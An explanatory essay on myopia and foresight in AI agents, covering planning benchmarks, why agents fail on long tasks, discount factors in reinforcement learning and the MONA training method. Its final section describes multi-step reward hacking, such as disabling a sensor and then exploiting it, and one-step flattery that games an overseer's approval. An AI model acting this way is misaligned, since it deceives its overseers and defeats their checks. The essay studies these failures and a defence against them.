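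Wu and colleagues' myopic training would still reward a model for anticipating "astronomer", because doing so improves its current prediction. A model trained this way may still look ahead, so a small myopia gap does not show that a cognitively myopic model would perform almost as well as a normal one.

Training gives a network only a weak incentive to plan for most words, because they are easy to predict without knowing the writer's plan. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is also hard to learn, since a model needs a different way of preparing for each kind of target. A model may learn to plan only after it has exhausted simpler ways to reduce its error, which would explain why planning appears first in larger models and in common constructions such as the choice between "a" and "an".

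Teacher forcing may further weaken the incentive to plan, because a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" before it predicts the noun. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output could create more pressure to plan, because the model then has to continue from what it wrote.

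## Do language-model agents fail for want of foresight?

A language-model agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act repeatedly, for example by clicking links or running commands, and shows it the result each time. These agents sometimes fail because they choose an early step without working out where it leads. Many of their other failures have nothing to do with foresight, such as when they forget an instruction, misread a screen, or make one slip in a hundred easy steps. Agents do worse as tasks get longer, but we can't tell from that alone how much of the decline comes from short-sightedness.

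### Foresight and execution

A long task requires foresight if the agent has to choose an early step with a later one in mind, and execution if the agent has to get many steps right, whether or not they affect each other.

Suppose an agent copies 100 invoices into a spreadsheet and gets each one right 99% of the time. There is nothing to plan, because no invoice affects any other. But the chance of a spreadsheet without mistakes is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation round to find how long a task an agent can finish. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps the agent can complete with an overall success rate of s is

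H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing a task ten times as long, about 693 steps.

The formula assumes that every step is equally risky, errors are independent, and the agent never corrects them. Corrections make a large difference. If the invoice agent corrected nine in ten of its mistakes, it would produce a perfect spreadsheet 90% of the time.

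Now suppose the agent never slips, but must first choose between two databases, only one of which can handle a request that arrives at step 100. If both look equally good at the start, an agent that does not look ahead fails half the time. With seven such choices, it succeeds less than 1% of the time. Success therefore falls exponentially with the number of such choices, just as it falls with the number of steps when an agent makes slips, and a graph of success against task length can look the same in both cases. To tell the two causes apart, researchers have to vary either the number of steps or the number of choices that need foresight while holding the other fixed.

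### Planning puzzles

A classic test of foresight is Blocksworld, in which an agent rearranges stacks of blocks on a table. It can move one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it. Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B is on the table beside them. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Putting B on C meets half the goal but buries A, which has to end up on top. The right first move is to put C on the table, though this meets neither half of the goal. An agent that counted only the goals met after each move would put B on C and get stuck, because the only move left would be to take B off again.

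Researchers write these puzzles in a formal language that specifies what each action requires and what it changes. A program called VAL can then check any proposed plan by working through it from the initial arrangement. For each action, VAL confirms that the required conditions hold and applies the changes, then it tests whether the final arrangement meets the goal. One illegal move invalidates the whole plan, so even these puzzles test execution as well as foresight.

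Early language models planned badly. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati et al., 2024) argued that they could not plan on their own, and several other studies reached similar conclusions. The Blocksworld problems in PlanBench, a common test set at the time, had at most five blocks and needed at most 16 moves.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much harder puzzles. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models could not use tools, and the validation program VAL checked every plan. For comparison, they ran conventional planning programs for up to 30 minutes per task. They also tested the models on a version of each task with every name replaced by a random string,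 so that words such as "truck" and "drive" gave no hints.

| Solver | Tasks solved, of 360 | Solved when disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (a standard planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a 2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |

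GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 answer directly, while the other language models write out long reasoning first. Several of these reasoning models produced valid plans of more than 200 steps, so the claim that language models cannot plan is out of date. However, the models need far more computation than the conventional planners, which typically take only seconds on one processor.

Memory of similar puzzles probably doesn't explain the result. In its written reasoning on the disguised tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly recognised four of the eight kinds of puzzle from their structure and never recognised the other four. The disguise made it fail seven tasks of the kinds it recognised and seven of the kinds it didn't.

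It is less clear how much foresight the scores demonstrate, because the test accepts any valid plan, however long. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the goal towers from the bottom. This always works and requires much less thought about later moves than finding a short plan. Sokoban offers no such routine, because a badly pushed box may stay stuck. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 tasks there, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better in Floortile, by 25 tasks to 21, even though the robots in it paint a floor and can trap themselves because they cannot cross painted tiles. A fixed painting order might reduce the need for foresight there too.

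### Following a ready-made plan

Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning by giving models the plan. Each model received a list of five-letter words paired with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn it was given one of the words, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The word determined exactly which number to add, regardless of what the model had done on earlier turns.

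Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, even though the task required no knowledge or planning that the smaller ones lacked.

Accuracy also fell as a run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers was wrong. The larger that share, the worse the models did at turn 100. Apparently, a model that has learned to continue text tends to follow mistakes with more mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after a flawless record, but they too got worse when the record contained errors. Earlier errors in the run cause these failures, so looking further ahead would not prevent them.

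Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer were equally accurate whatever the record contained, perhaps because they worked out each turn from scratch.

Reasoning in writing also increased the number of additions a model could do in one turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed at even four, while DeepSeek-R1, the version that reasons in writing, managed more than 100. At a success rate of at least 80%, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 additions, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula above, GPT-5 made roughly one mistake in 9,750 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one in 1,940. These are all 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

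These results bear on a dispute about whether reasoning models really reason. Shojaee and colleagues argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that they do not, because they fail when a puzzle gets long enough. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,023 moves with ten discs. A player who knew the method perfectly but made each move with 99.9% accuracy would finish only 36% of the time. Sinha and colleagues point out that the models followed the correct plan for many steps before they failed, so they evidently knew it.

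### Written reasoning as a way to plan

A model can write out its reasoning instead of looking ahead inside the network. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task, for example, a model that is allowed to reason before answering can search backward from the goal, writing one lookup per line, and then name the first step.

When a model reasons in writing, the difficulty thus shifts from looking ahead to carrying out each step correctly. The task also becomes longer, which gives the model more chances to make mistakes. On the disguised puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more than on the ordinary ones and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

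Comparing a model's scores with and without written reasoning would give only an approximate measure of how much foresight helps. Adding numbers needs no foresight, yet the DeepSeek model that reasoned in writing managed more than 100 steps, while the one that didn't managed fewer than four. If written reasoning also raised a score on Blocksworld, part of the gain would come from fewer mistakes in individual steps. The comparison could also underestimate foresight, because a model that answers directly may still plan inside the network, as the rhyming experiments suggest. DeepSeek-R1 also had extra training, so written reasoning isn't the only difference between the two DeepSeek models.

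Written reasoning has sometimes been of little help in games. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning When to Plan* that reasoning models had done only slightly better than direct answering on BALROG, a collection of games for testing agents.

Their own experiments suggest that an agent can plan too often. They tested Llama-3.3-70B in Crafter, a simplified Minecraft-style game, and in a network of places that the agent had to explore. They had the model write a new plan at every step, at fixed intervals, or never. Planning at intervals worked best in both settings. In the network, agents that planned at every step backtracked most often, presumably because each new plan interrupted the previous one. Asking the model to plan only when necessary did not solve the problem, since it tended to plan either always or never.

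Paglieri and colleagues then trained a smaller model to decide when to plan. With reinforcement learning alone, this model did worse than one that never planned. It did better only after it had first learned from example runs that contained plans. Even then, it completed the game by collecting diamonds only when a person wrote plans for it. The agent could carry out those plans, so it had mainly lacked strategy. But the person could also give it new plans during the game, which may have corrected some of its mistakes.

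### Diagnosing failed runs

Another approach is to read the records of failed runs and classify what went wrong. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened tasks by inserting steps or joining separate tasks.

Success stayed fairly steady at first and then dropped sharply. A constant error rate per step would instead make success fall fastest at the beginning and then level off, as 0.99ᵗ does. So either the agents became less reliable as tasks got longer, or the added steps were harder. Both explanations are compatible with a lack of foresight, but also with growing confusion about what has already happened.

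The team sorted failures into seven types. Four arise during a run: misjudging the surroundings, misunderstanding instructions, planning badly, and building on earlier mistakes. These four made up 72.5% of failures. The other 27.5% came from limited memory, forgetting, and false assumptions. Planning errors and forgetting became especially common in longer tasks.

Only planning errors are mainly about the future, and even some of those involve a step needed immediately. One agent deleted a database backup before it had finished transferring the data, which a little foresight would have prevented. Another needed to find the answer with the most votes but never sorted the answers by votes, which was its immediate next step. Forgetting errors involve information the agent has already received. An agent on a shopping site filtered for new products but much later put a refurbished one in the basket,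 even though the requirement for a new product was still in its input text.

A language model assigned the labels, and the team compared its labels with a person's on 40 runs. Their agreement was 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two human experts agreed at only 0.61, so the types of failure are not sharply separated. One run can also have several labels, and a bad plan may result from forgetting a condition. So the percentages are a rough guide to what went wrong, and they do not show what would have prevented it.

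### The same agents with lookahead

The best evidence that lack of foresight causes failures comes from experiments that add lookahead to an agent and change nothing else. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, using questions that an agent answers by following links between facts. For example, to find the country where a film's director was born, the agent goes from the film to the director, then to the birthplace, then to the country. Each question came with facts that always included a route to the answer.

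The researchers compared four ways of choosing the next link:

- **Single step** takes the link that looks best now.
- **Beam search** keeps several routes open, but ranks them by how good their links have looked so far.
- **Lookahead** tries out a few further steps after each link and judges where they lead.
- **FLARE**, the team's own method, uses a tree search that normally goes three steps deep. It scores whole routes, uses those scores to revise its estimate of the first link, takes one step and then searches again.

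The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on three test sets, averaged over four language models and two agent designs.

| Method | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8 | 78.2 | 76.5 |
| Beam search | 63.3 | 81.8 | 79.0 |
| Lookahead | 66.5 | 84.7 | 81.6 |
| FLARE | 71.8 | 89.9 | 87.8 |

Simple lookahead scored five to seven percentage points higher than single-step choice, and FLARE scored 11 to 12 points higher. Foresight could also make up for a model's smaller size. With FLARE, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 beat the much stronger GPT-4o, which chose step by step, in five of the six combinations of test set and agent design, and trailed it by a tenth of a point in the sixth.

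Some first steps scored well immediately but led to a poor region of the graph. Single-step agents fell into these traps 56% of the time and beam search 72%, compared with 24% for lookahead and 18% for FLARE. Considering more routes does not help if the agent still judges them by their immediate appeal. When every agent had to take the correct first step, the differences in performance disappeared. When every agent had to step into the trap, all of them failed. In this setting, most of the advantage of lookahead came from getting the first choice right.

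Extra computation does not explain the gains, because single-step agents improved very little when they were allowed more tokens. However, the setting suited lookahead unusually well, since the agent could see exactly where each link led, and the models were old by 2026 standards.

Wang, Wu and colleagues treat step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy and prove that such a policy can do arbitrarily badly. Their proof covers the worst case, in which a step's score contains no information about what follows. A real model's score for a link may already reflect some idea of where the link leads, so the single-step agents were probably not fully myopic. A cognitively myopic agent might lose more than the table suggests.

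FLARE also helped on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. An agent that wrote down a thought before each action completed 61.3% of the tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. But an agent trained with reinforcement learning that also reasoned in writing reached 77.4% without added search. Training can apparently provide much of the benefit of lookahead.

### When lookahead did not help

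Even within the same experiments, a wider search sometimes beat a little lookahead. On GrailQA, with an agent design called Think-on-Graph, simple lookahead beat single-step choice but did slightly worse than beam search with all four models, though FLARE still did best.

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) found much weaker results when the model itself had to decide how to use lookahead. They gave nine models a simulator that could show the result of any action before the agent took it. For the four interactive tasks, the simulator was a copy of the real environment, so its predictions were accurate. These tasks included crossing a grid without falling into holes (FrozenLake), moving through a three-dimensional scene to a target (Navigation), and controlling a robot arm (PrimitiveSkill).

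| Task | Models that improved | Unchanged | Models that got worse | GPT-5's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 4 | 1 | 4 | 77% → 89% |
| Sokoban | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6% → 14% |
| PrimitiveSkill | 2 | 0 | 7 | 19% → 20% |
| Navigation | 0 | 1 | 8 | 74% → 71% |

GPT-5 gained most in FrozenLake and Sokoban, where a single wrong move can ruin an attempt. That is what one would expect if the simulator was supplying useful foresight. In Navigation, an agent can usually turn around, so there was probably less to gain from trying a move in the simulator first. The Sokoban gain is small in absolute terms, though, probably five more levels out of 64.

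Many models hardly used the simulator. GPT-5 ran it in 21% of the interactive tasks. Llama 4 Maverick ran it in almost all of them, and its average success rate fell from 35% to 27%. When Qian and colleagues forced the agents to simulate before acting, average performance dropped on every task. Agents that ran more simulations tended to do worse, partly because they kept revising their plans without making progress, and partly because they misread the results.

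In FLARE, a search program selects which futures to examine, compares them and uses the result to make the first choice, whereas Qian and colleagues' agents had to work out for themselves what to simulate and what to conclude from the results. Those agents had accurate information about the future, so an agent may act short-sightedly even when foresight is available.

Lookahead also depends on what the agent knows about the present. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that when the agent could observe only part of its surroundings, deeper search alone eventually stopped helping. But more computation kept improving decisions when the agent based its simulations on facts it had extracted from experience.

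### What METR's time horizon measures

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is the time horizon used by METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes this from a task's horizon, which is the number of steps the task requires.

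Neither number measures how much foresight a task needs. A person might spend eight hours copying invoices without making one decision that affects a later one, whereas a ten-minute choice about the structure of a database might determine whether the next month's work succeeds. A model could therefore gain a longer time horizon by planning better, by making fewer slips, or by noticing and fixing more of them. Chen and colleagues add that the software around a model often limits the length of the tasks it can finish, so the same model can complete longer tasks with better software.

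Sinha and colleagues show that a time horizon can grow rapidly even when accuracy on each step improves very little. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 214 minutes. Suppose that every minute of human work is one step and that any mistake causes the task to fail. Sinha and colleagues' formula then requires an accuracy of 99.68% per step for a horizon of 214 minutes, and 99.93% for a horizon of 16 hours. In this simplified picture, an increase of a quarter of a percentage point makes the horizon four and a half times as long, with no change in foresight.

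Sixteen hours is also about as far as METR can currently measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. It also published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June but did not consider them robust. The estimates also depend on the statistical model. A correction that METR described in *Impact of Modelling Assumptions on Time Horizon Results* (March 2026) lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

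## What does it cost to reward an agent only for its next step?

An agent rewarded only for its next step can do well if useful steps earn something straight away. If the only reward comes at the end of a task, the agent may learn nothing. Many training experiments reduce the weight of later rewards, but few remove them completely, so there is better evidence about mild myopia than about full myopia. The loss in performance is clearest in agents that get nothing in place of the missing rewards. In MONA, agents get an overseer's judgment of how useful each step will be later.

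### How later rewards reach earlier actions

A common training method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, the agent moves this estimate towards

R + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there.

Suppose an agent gets 10 points for reaching the end of a five-step corridor. Its estimates of each step's value start at zero, and each update replaces the old estimate completely. The first trip raises the estimate for the fifth step to 10. The second raises the estimate for the fourth step to 10γ, where γ is the discount factor, because the next step is now valued at 10. After five trips, the estimate for the first step is 10γ⁴, which is 6.6 at γ = 0.9 and 0.016 at γ = 0.2. At γ = 0, the estimates for the first four steps stay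 at zero however many trips the agent makes.

An agent with γ = 0.2 and exact estimates would still walk down the corridor, because the discounted reward of 0.016 is greater than zero. But a distraction worth 0.02, or an estimation error of that size, could make it turn back. An agent with γ = 0 has no reason to take any of the first four steps, even with perfect estimates. Results at a low γ can therefore understate how much an agent loses when it is fully myopic.

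Policy-gradient methods, the other main family, make each action more or less likely according to the discounted total of the rewards that followed it. At γ = 0, an action gets credit only for the reward that immediately follows it.

Ignoring later rewards does have the advantage of removing their noise. If the reward at every step varies independently with variance σ², the return has variance σ²/(1 − γ²). This is about 5σ² at γ = 0.9 and 50σ² at γ = 0.99, but only σ² at γ = 0. A myopic agent can therefore learn its immediate rewards from much less experience, which helps if those rewards are a good guide to what it should do.

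### Greedy choice with the values of random play

Many standard tasks need surprisingly little search. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) studied 155 of them: 67 based on Atari video games, 55 on levels from the Procgen games, and 33 on small MiniGrid grid worlds. Their program found every state the agent could reach, up to tens of millions per task, so they could calculate exactly which actions were best.

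They also tested a very simple learning method. At each step, it tries every possible sequence of k actions m times, playing at random after each try until the task ends, and averages the total reward for each sequence. It then commits to the first action of the best sequence and starts again from the next step. With k = 1, it greedily chooses the action with the highest estimated value under random play.

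The effective horizon measures how much experience this method needs. If the agent has A actions to choose from, it is the smallest value, over all k, of

H = k + log_A(m)

where m is the number of random plays that gives the method at least a 50% chance of finding the best policy. For a task of T steps, the method needs T² × Aᴴ steps of experience in total. With four actions, k = 1 and m = 16, for example, H is 3, and a ten-step task takes 6,400 steps of experience.

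An agent that always took the action with the highest value under random play was optimal in 104 of the 155 tasks. These included 80 of the 95 tasks that PPO, a widely used training algorithm, solved within five million steps, but only 24 of the 60 that it didn't solve.

The tasks had no randomness, which makes planning easier. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), added a 25% chance at every step that the game would repeat the agent's previous action. An agent that always chose the action with the highest expected return, assuming random play afterward, still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return in more than half of the tasks.

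### Why this is less myopic than it sounds

The agent in these calculations compares actions only one step ahead, but the values it compares include every reward until the end of the task. Suppose a lock opens only after the right sequence of ten left or right turns, and opening it earns a reward of 1, the only reward in the task. If the remaining turns are random, a correct first turn leads to the lock opening once in 512 attempts, so its value is 1/512. A wrong first turn has a value of zero because the lock can no longer open. An agent that knows these values at every step can find the whole combination by always choosing the turn with the higher value. An agent that compares only immediate rewards has no basis for choosing the first turn, since both options earn zero.

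Estimating such small values takes a lot of experience. An agent that makes the correct first turn and then plays randomly would need about 355 attempts to have an even chance of opening the lock once. The effective horizon of a task like this is therefore about as long as the task itself, even though one step of search is enough.

Laidlaw and colleagues also calculated a quantity that comes much closer to the cost of myopic rewards. The "effective planning window", W, is the number of steps whose rewards an agent must count to act optimally if it ignores everything afterwards. An agent rewarded only for its next step is sure to be optimal only if W = 1. The results for five levels of the same maze game show how much W can vary:

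| Maze level | Steps allowed | Search needed with random play's values | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, first | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| Easy, second | 30 | 1 | 23 |
| Easy, third | 30 | 1 | 3 |
| Hard | 30 | 1 | 15 |
| Exploration | 100 | 1 | 76 |

Choosing the action with the highest value under random play is optimal on all five levels, but choosing the one with the highest immediate reward is sure to work only on the first, presumably because the goal there is one move from the start. The gap is also large in the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road. For the first 70 steps of the game, searching one step ahead is enough with the values of random play, but W is 66.

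Random play can also mislead. In the first 100 steps of Pong, an agent that relies on the values of random play must search 42 steps ahead, while an agent that ignores all later rewards needs to search only 25. This may be because a random player soon wastes a good position, so its results are a poor guide to what a competent player could do from there.

All these tasks are short, lasting between 10 and 200 steps. In most of the Atari tasks each step lasts half a second, so the shortest cover five seconds of play. But an agent that always chose the action with the highest value under random play also did reasonably well on seven full-length Atari games. It beat both PPO and another standard algorithm, DQN, on two of the games, and at least one of the two algorithms on three more.

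Restricting search to one step is therefore often cheap, and restricting reward to one step often isn't.

### Experiments with the discount factor

Most experiments on standard tasks vary γ within a range that still counts many future steps. If every step gives the same reward, the discounted rewards add up to 1/(1 − γ) times that reward, so γ = 0.99 gives the future about as much weight as 100 undiscounted steps. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares four settings on Atari games using IMPALA, a DeepMind training system. The scores are medians across games, expressed as a percentage of a human player's score, and are reported for two ways of choosing the starting position.

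| γ | 1/(1 − γ) | Start from human play | Start after idle moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 144.4% | 191.8% |
| 0.995 | 200 | 211.9% | 257.1% |
| 0.998 | 500 | 208.5% | 210.7% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 114.9% | 153.0% |

Raising the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.995 increased the median score by about a third or more, but raising it further to 0.999 lowered the score by more than that gain. This fits the earlier finding by Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues that the best planning horizon is often shorter than the true one when an agent has limited data.

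In another Atari study, *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020), agents with γ = 0.9 had the best average performance across games, although 0.99 was better in most individual games. A few large gains presumably raised the average, such as scores 18% higher in Ms. Pac-Man and 15% higher in Seaquest. The paper suggests that mild myopia helps an agent attend to urgent threats. Even at γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away has 35% of its full weight.

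A short horizon can also be useful early in training. *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) compares a fixed discount factor γ of 0.99 with one that rises as the agent learns. After 20 million steps, agents with the rising γ averaged 13,031 in Q*bert, compared with 7,960 for the fixed γ, but did slightly worse in Breakout, with 356 compared with 363. Much of the Q*bert gain came from learning faster. After 50 million steps, agents with the fixed γ had reached 12,958, 7% below the 13,997 of those with the rising one. In Seaquest, the rising γ increased the average from 4,072 to 6,095, but only because two of its five runs scored more than 11,000. The other three scored about 2,600.

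Robots that clear objects from a table show a similar pattern at much lower values of γ. A robot may have to push crowded objects apart before it can grasp one, so some pushes are useful only because they make later grasps possible. In *Learning Synergies between Pushing and Grasping with Self-supervised Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a short-sighted robot with γ = 0.2 improved faster at grasping at first but ended up worse at it than the normal version.

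Even the short-sighted robot gave some weight to the next grasp. If a push earns nothing itself but makes possible a grasp worth 1 point, the push has a value of 0.2 for that robot and zero for a fully myopic one. *Optimizing the Long-Term Behaviour of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pushing and Grasping* (2022) tested a fully myopic robot (γ = 0) in a task with sparse rewards and found that only robots with a higher γ could solve the task reliably in the training time available. Once γ was well above zero, its exact value mattered less. Robots trained with γ = 0.99 matched or outperformed those trained with 0.8 in all but one comparison, usually by a small margin. The study trained only one robot per setting, so chance may explain some of these differences.

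In other tasks, even a γ close to 1 is too low. *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (2021) describes an agent that must choose a partner to cooperate with. Agents with γ = 0.9 or 0.99 got stuck at a mediocre score of 25. Agents with γ = 0.999 performed nearly as well as the undiscounted agent only in the version where opportunities were most frequent.

The earlier calculation for delayed payments suggests why. For a partner worth twice as much as the one on offer, an agent with γ = 0.9 will wait at most six steps, one with 0.99 will wait 68, and one with 0.999 will wait 692. If better partners take longer than that to find, the agent settles for the first one, and more training reinforces that choice.

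### Training language-model agents on whole tasks

Suppose a user's request has two equally likely meanings. A chatbot that guesses satisfies the user half the time, so its expected reward is 0.5. If it asks which meaning the user intended, it earns nothing for that reply but has a 95% chance of giving a satisfactory answer in the next one. Training on single replies therefore teaches the chatbot to guess, while training on the whole conversation teaches it to ask, as long as the discount factor γ is above 0.53.

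Rewarding the whole task brings back the noise that myopic training avoids. If an agent gets each later step right 95% of the time, a correct first move followed by 50 more steps succeeds only 8% of the time, so during training the right first move is usually followed by failure.

*From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in language-model agents. GRPO, a popular training method, runs several attempts at the same task and compares each result with the group's average. Every action in an attempt gets the same credit, whether or not it helped. This worked well for short interactions but became unstable as they got longer. In a task that used a search tool, the agent's chance of success could change sharply after a good or bad search, and allowing more turns widened the gap between its actual chance at each point and the group's average. PPO, which uses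 a learned value function to judge actions separately, was more stable but slower because it had to learn that function first.

Their own method scores each step by comparing the agent's actions with those from successful attempts, treating differently worded actions with the same meaning as similar. They report that these scores can train an agent even without a reward for the final outcome. But the scores still depend on knowing which attempts succeeded, so each step's score contains information about the future.

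Agents can also learn by imitating a stronger model, and the designer then chooses how much of each example to use. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to work in a computer terminal by imitating runs of DeepSeek-V3.2. They trained separate versions on roughly the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens of each run, then gave each version eight attempts at every task in the Terminal-Bench test.

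| Tokens kept from each run | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Tasks solved at least six times | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Training time (hours) | 10 | 22 | 35 | 51 |

Models trained on the shortest examples tended to stop too early, while those trained on the longest sometimes ran too long. Successful runs by the latter averaged 12.7 rounds, compared with 10.8 at 12K. Dang and colleagues attribute the peak to a trade-off much like the one between γ and model accuracy. The agent learns about later stages of a task from longer examples, but those stages vary more, so it needs more data to learn from them.

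Training on selected long examples worked better than training on all of them. Dang and colleagues first trained a model on short examples, then continued training on the later parts of runs to which this model assigned the highest probability. At 16K, successful attempts rose from 110 to 126. Using only half of the long-run data still produced 122 successes and cut training time by 23%.

These models lacked experience of the later parts of tasks, which is different from being rewarded only for the next step. They were trained to match each step taken by their teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, which may have chosen even its first command with the whole task in mind. A model trained on 4K examples could therefore copy a far-sighted opening without learning how to finish the task.

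Experience of long tasks also seems to explain much of the improvement in KLong, a 106-billion-parameter agent. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested it mainly on PaperBench, where an agent tries to reproduce the results of research papers. Training on long runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, split into overlapping pieces, raised its score from 38.63 to 55.92 and its average number of turns from 115 to 733. This doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the agent was also learning from a stronger model's work on this kind of task.

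Liu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning in stages. A full attempt could take 12 hours, too slow for training, so they stopped each attempt at a time limit and had another model score the unfinished work. They extended the limit from one stage to the next. This added 6.67 points. Even at the shortest limit, they rewarded the agent for the combined result of many steps, so its training was never close to myopic.

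### Small losses and total failures

Recommendation, ride-hailing and advertising systems make many small decisions that are each rewarded quickly, so a short-sighted rule can work fairly well. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (2022) tests values of the discount factor γ from 0.5 to 0.999 on a dataset of short-video use. The main score improved as γ rose, but performance could fall when γ was too high, and the paper uses 0.99. The comparison doesn't include γ = 0, which would reward only the next step, and results on a dataset can't show how live users would have responded.

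The loss can be small, as in this ride-hailing example. Suppose a driver can take a £10 trip to a quiet suburb, where the next trip will be worth £6, or a £9 trip to the city centre, where the next will be worth £10. A myopic dispatcher chooses the first trip and earns £16 from the pair instead of £19. If this conflict arises in one pair of trips in ten, and both kinds of dispatcher earn £19 from each of the other pairs, the myopic one earns only 1.6% less overall. The loss is small because the best immediate choice is usually also the best in the long run, and a mistake leads to only one poor trip before the driver gets another request.

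Measuring such a loss in the field is difficult. If a company gave half its drivers a far-sighted dispatcher, those drivers would compete with the other half for the same passengers, making the comparison unfair. Switching the whole city back and forth between the two rules avoids most of this problem. For advertising, the length of the trial also matters. An extra advertisement earns money immediately, but users who dislike it may leave over a period of months, so a two-week trial would count most of the gain and miss most of the loss.

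An agent loses more by ignoring the future when a single bad choice can do lasting damage. *Receding-Horizon Pushing with Composable Object-Centric Policies* (2026) reports 6,600 simulated trials in which a robot pushed objects through cluttered scenes. The researchers varied how far ahead the robot searched, not how far ahead its rewards counted. Searching further ahead helped significantly when one possible route was very risky, but it did not always help, because the robot could not predict exactly how objects would move.

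The ten-turn lock is nearly the opposite of ride-hailing, because the first nine correct turns earn nothing and one wrong turn ruins the attempt. A myopic agent can learn the last turn, because it is rewarded immediately, but has to guess the other nine. It opens the lock once in 512 attempts, while an agent that considers the final reward at every turn can learn to open it every time.

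## Can an overseer's foresight replace the system's own?

An overseer can supply some of the foresight that a short-sighted agent lacks by immediately scoring each step for how useful it is likely to be later. The agent can then learn to prepare for the future even though later rewards play no part in its training. This works only as far as the overseer can recognise a good step, and it does not stop the agent from thinking ahead on its own.

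### How MONA trains an agent

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is a Google DeepMind training method based on this idea. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score through behaviour that its designer did not want. They focused on hacks that need at least two steps, such as disabling a sensor and later doing something the sensor would have caught.

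Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent in state s to choose the action a with the highest value of

r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

where r is the immediate reward and V(s′) is the total future reward the agent can expect from the next state. Through V, the payoff of a hack also reinforces the earlier step that set it up. MONA removes the second term and adds a different one:

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

A(s, a) is the non-myopic approval, the overseer's estimate of how much action a improves the agent's prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without observing what the action leads to.

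In each round of training, the agent attempts the task. The training program then splits the record of the attempt into single steps, adds the overseer's approval to each step's reward, and makes each action more or less likely based only on that sum.

Suppose a research agent can spend its first hour either reading or writing. Neither finishes the report, so r is zero for both. If the overseer gives reading an approval of 0.7 and writing 0.4, the agent learns to read first, without anyone waiting to see which choice leads to a better report.

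A MONA agent has no incentive to set up a later reward, but it can still earn approval by making its present action look better than it is. The method therefore does not prevent flattery, which works in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues argue that one-step hacks are usually easier to detect than multi-step ones.

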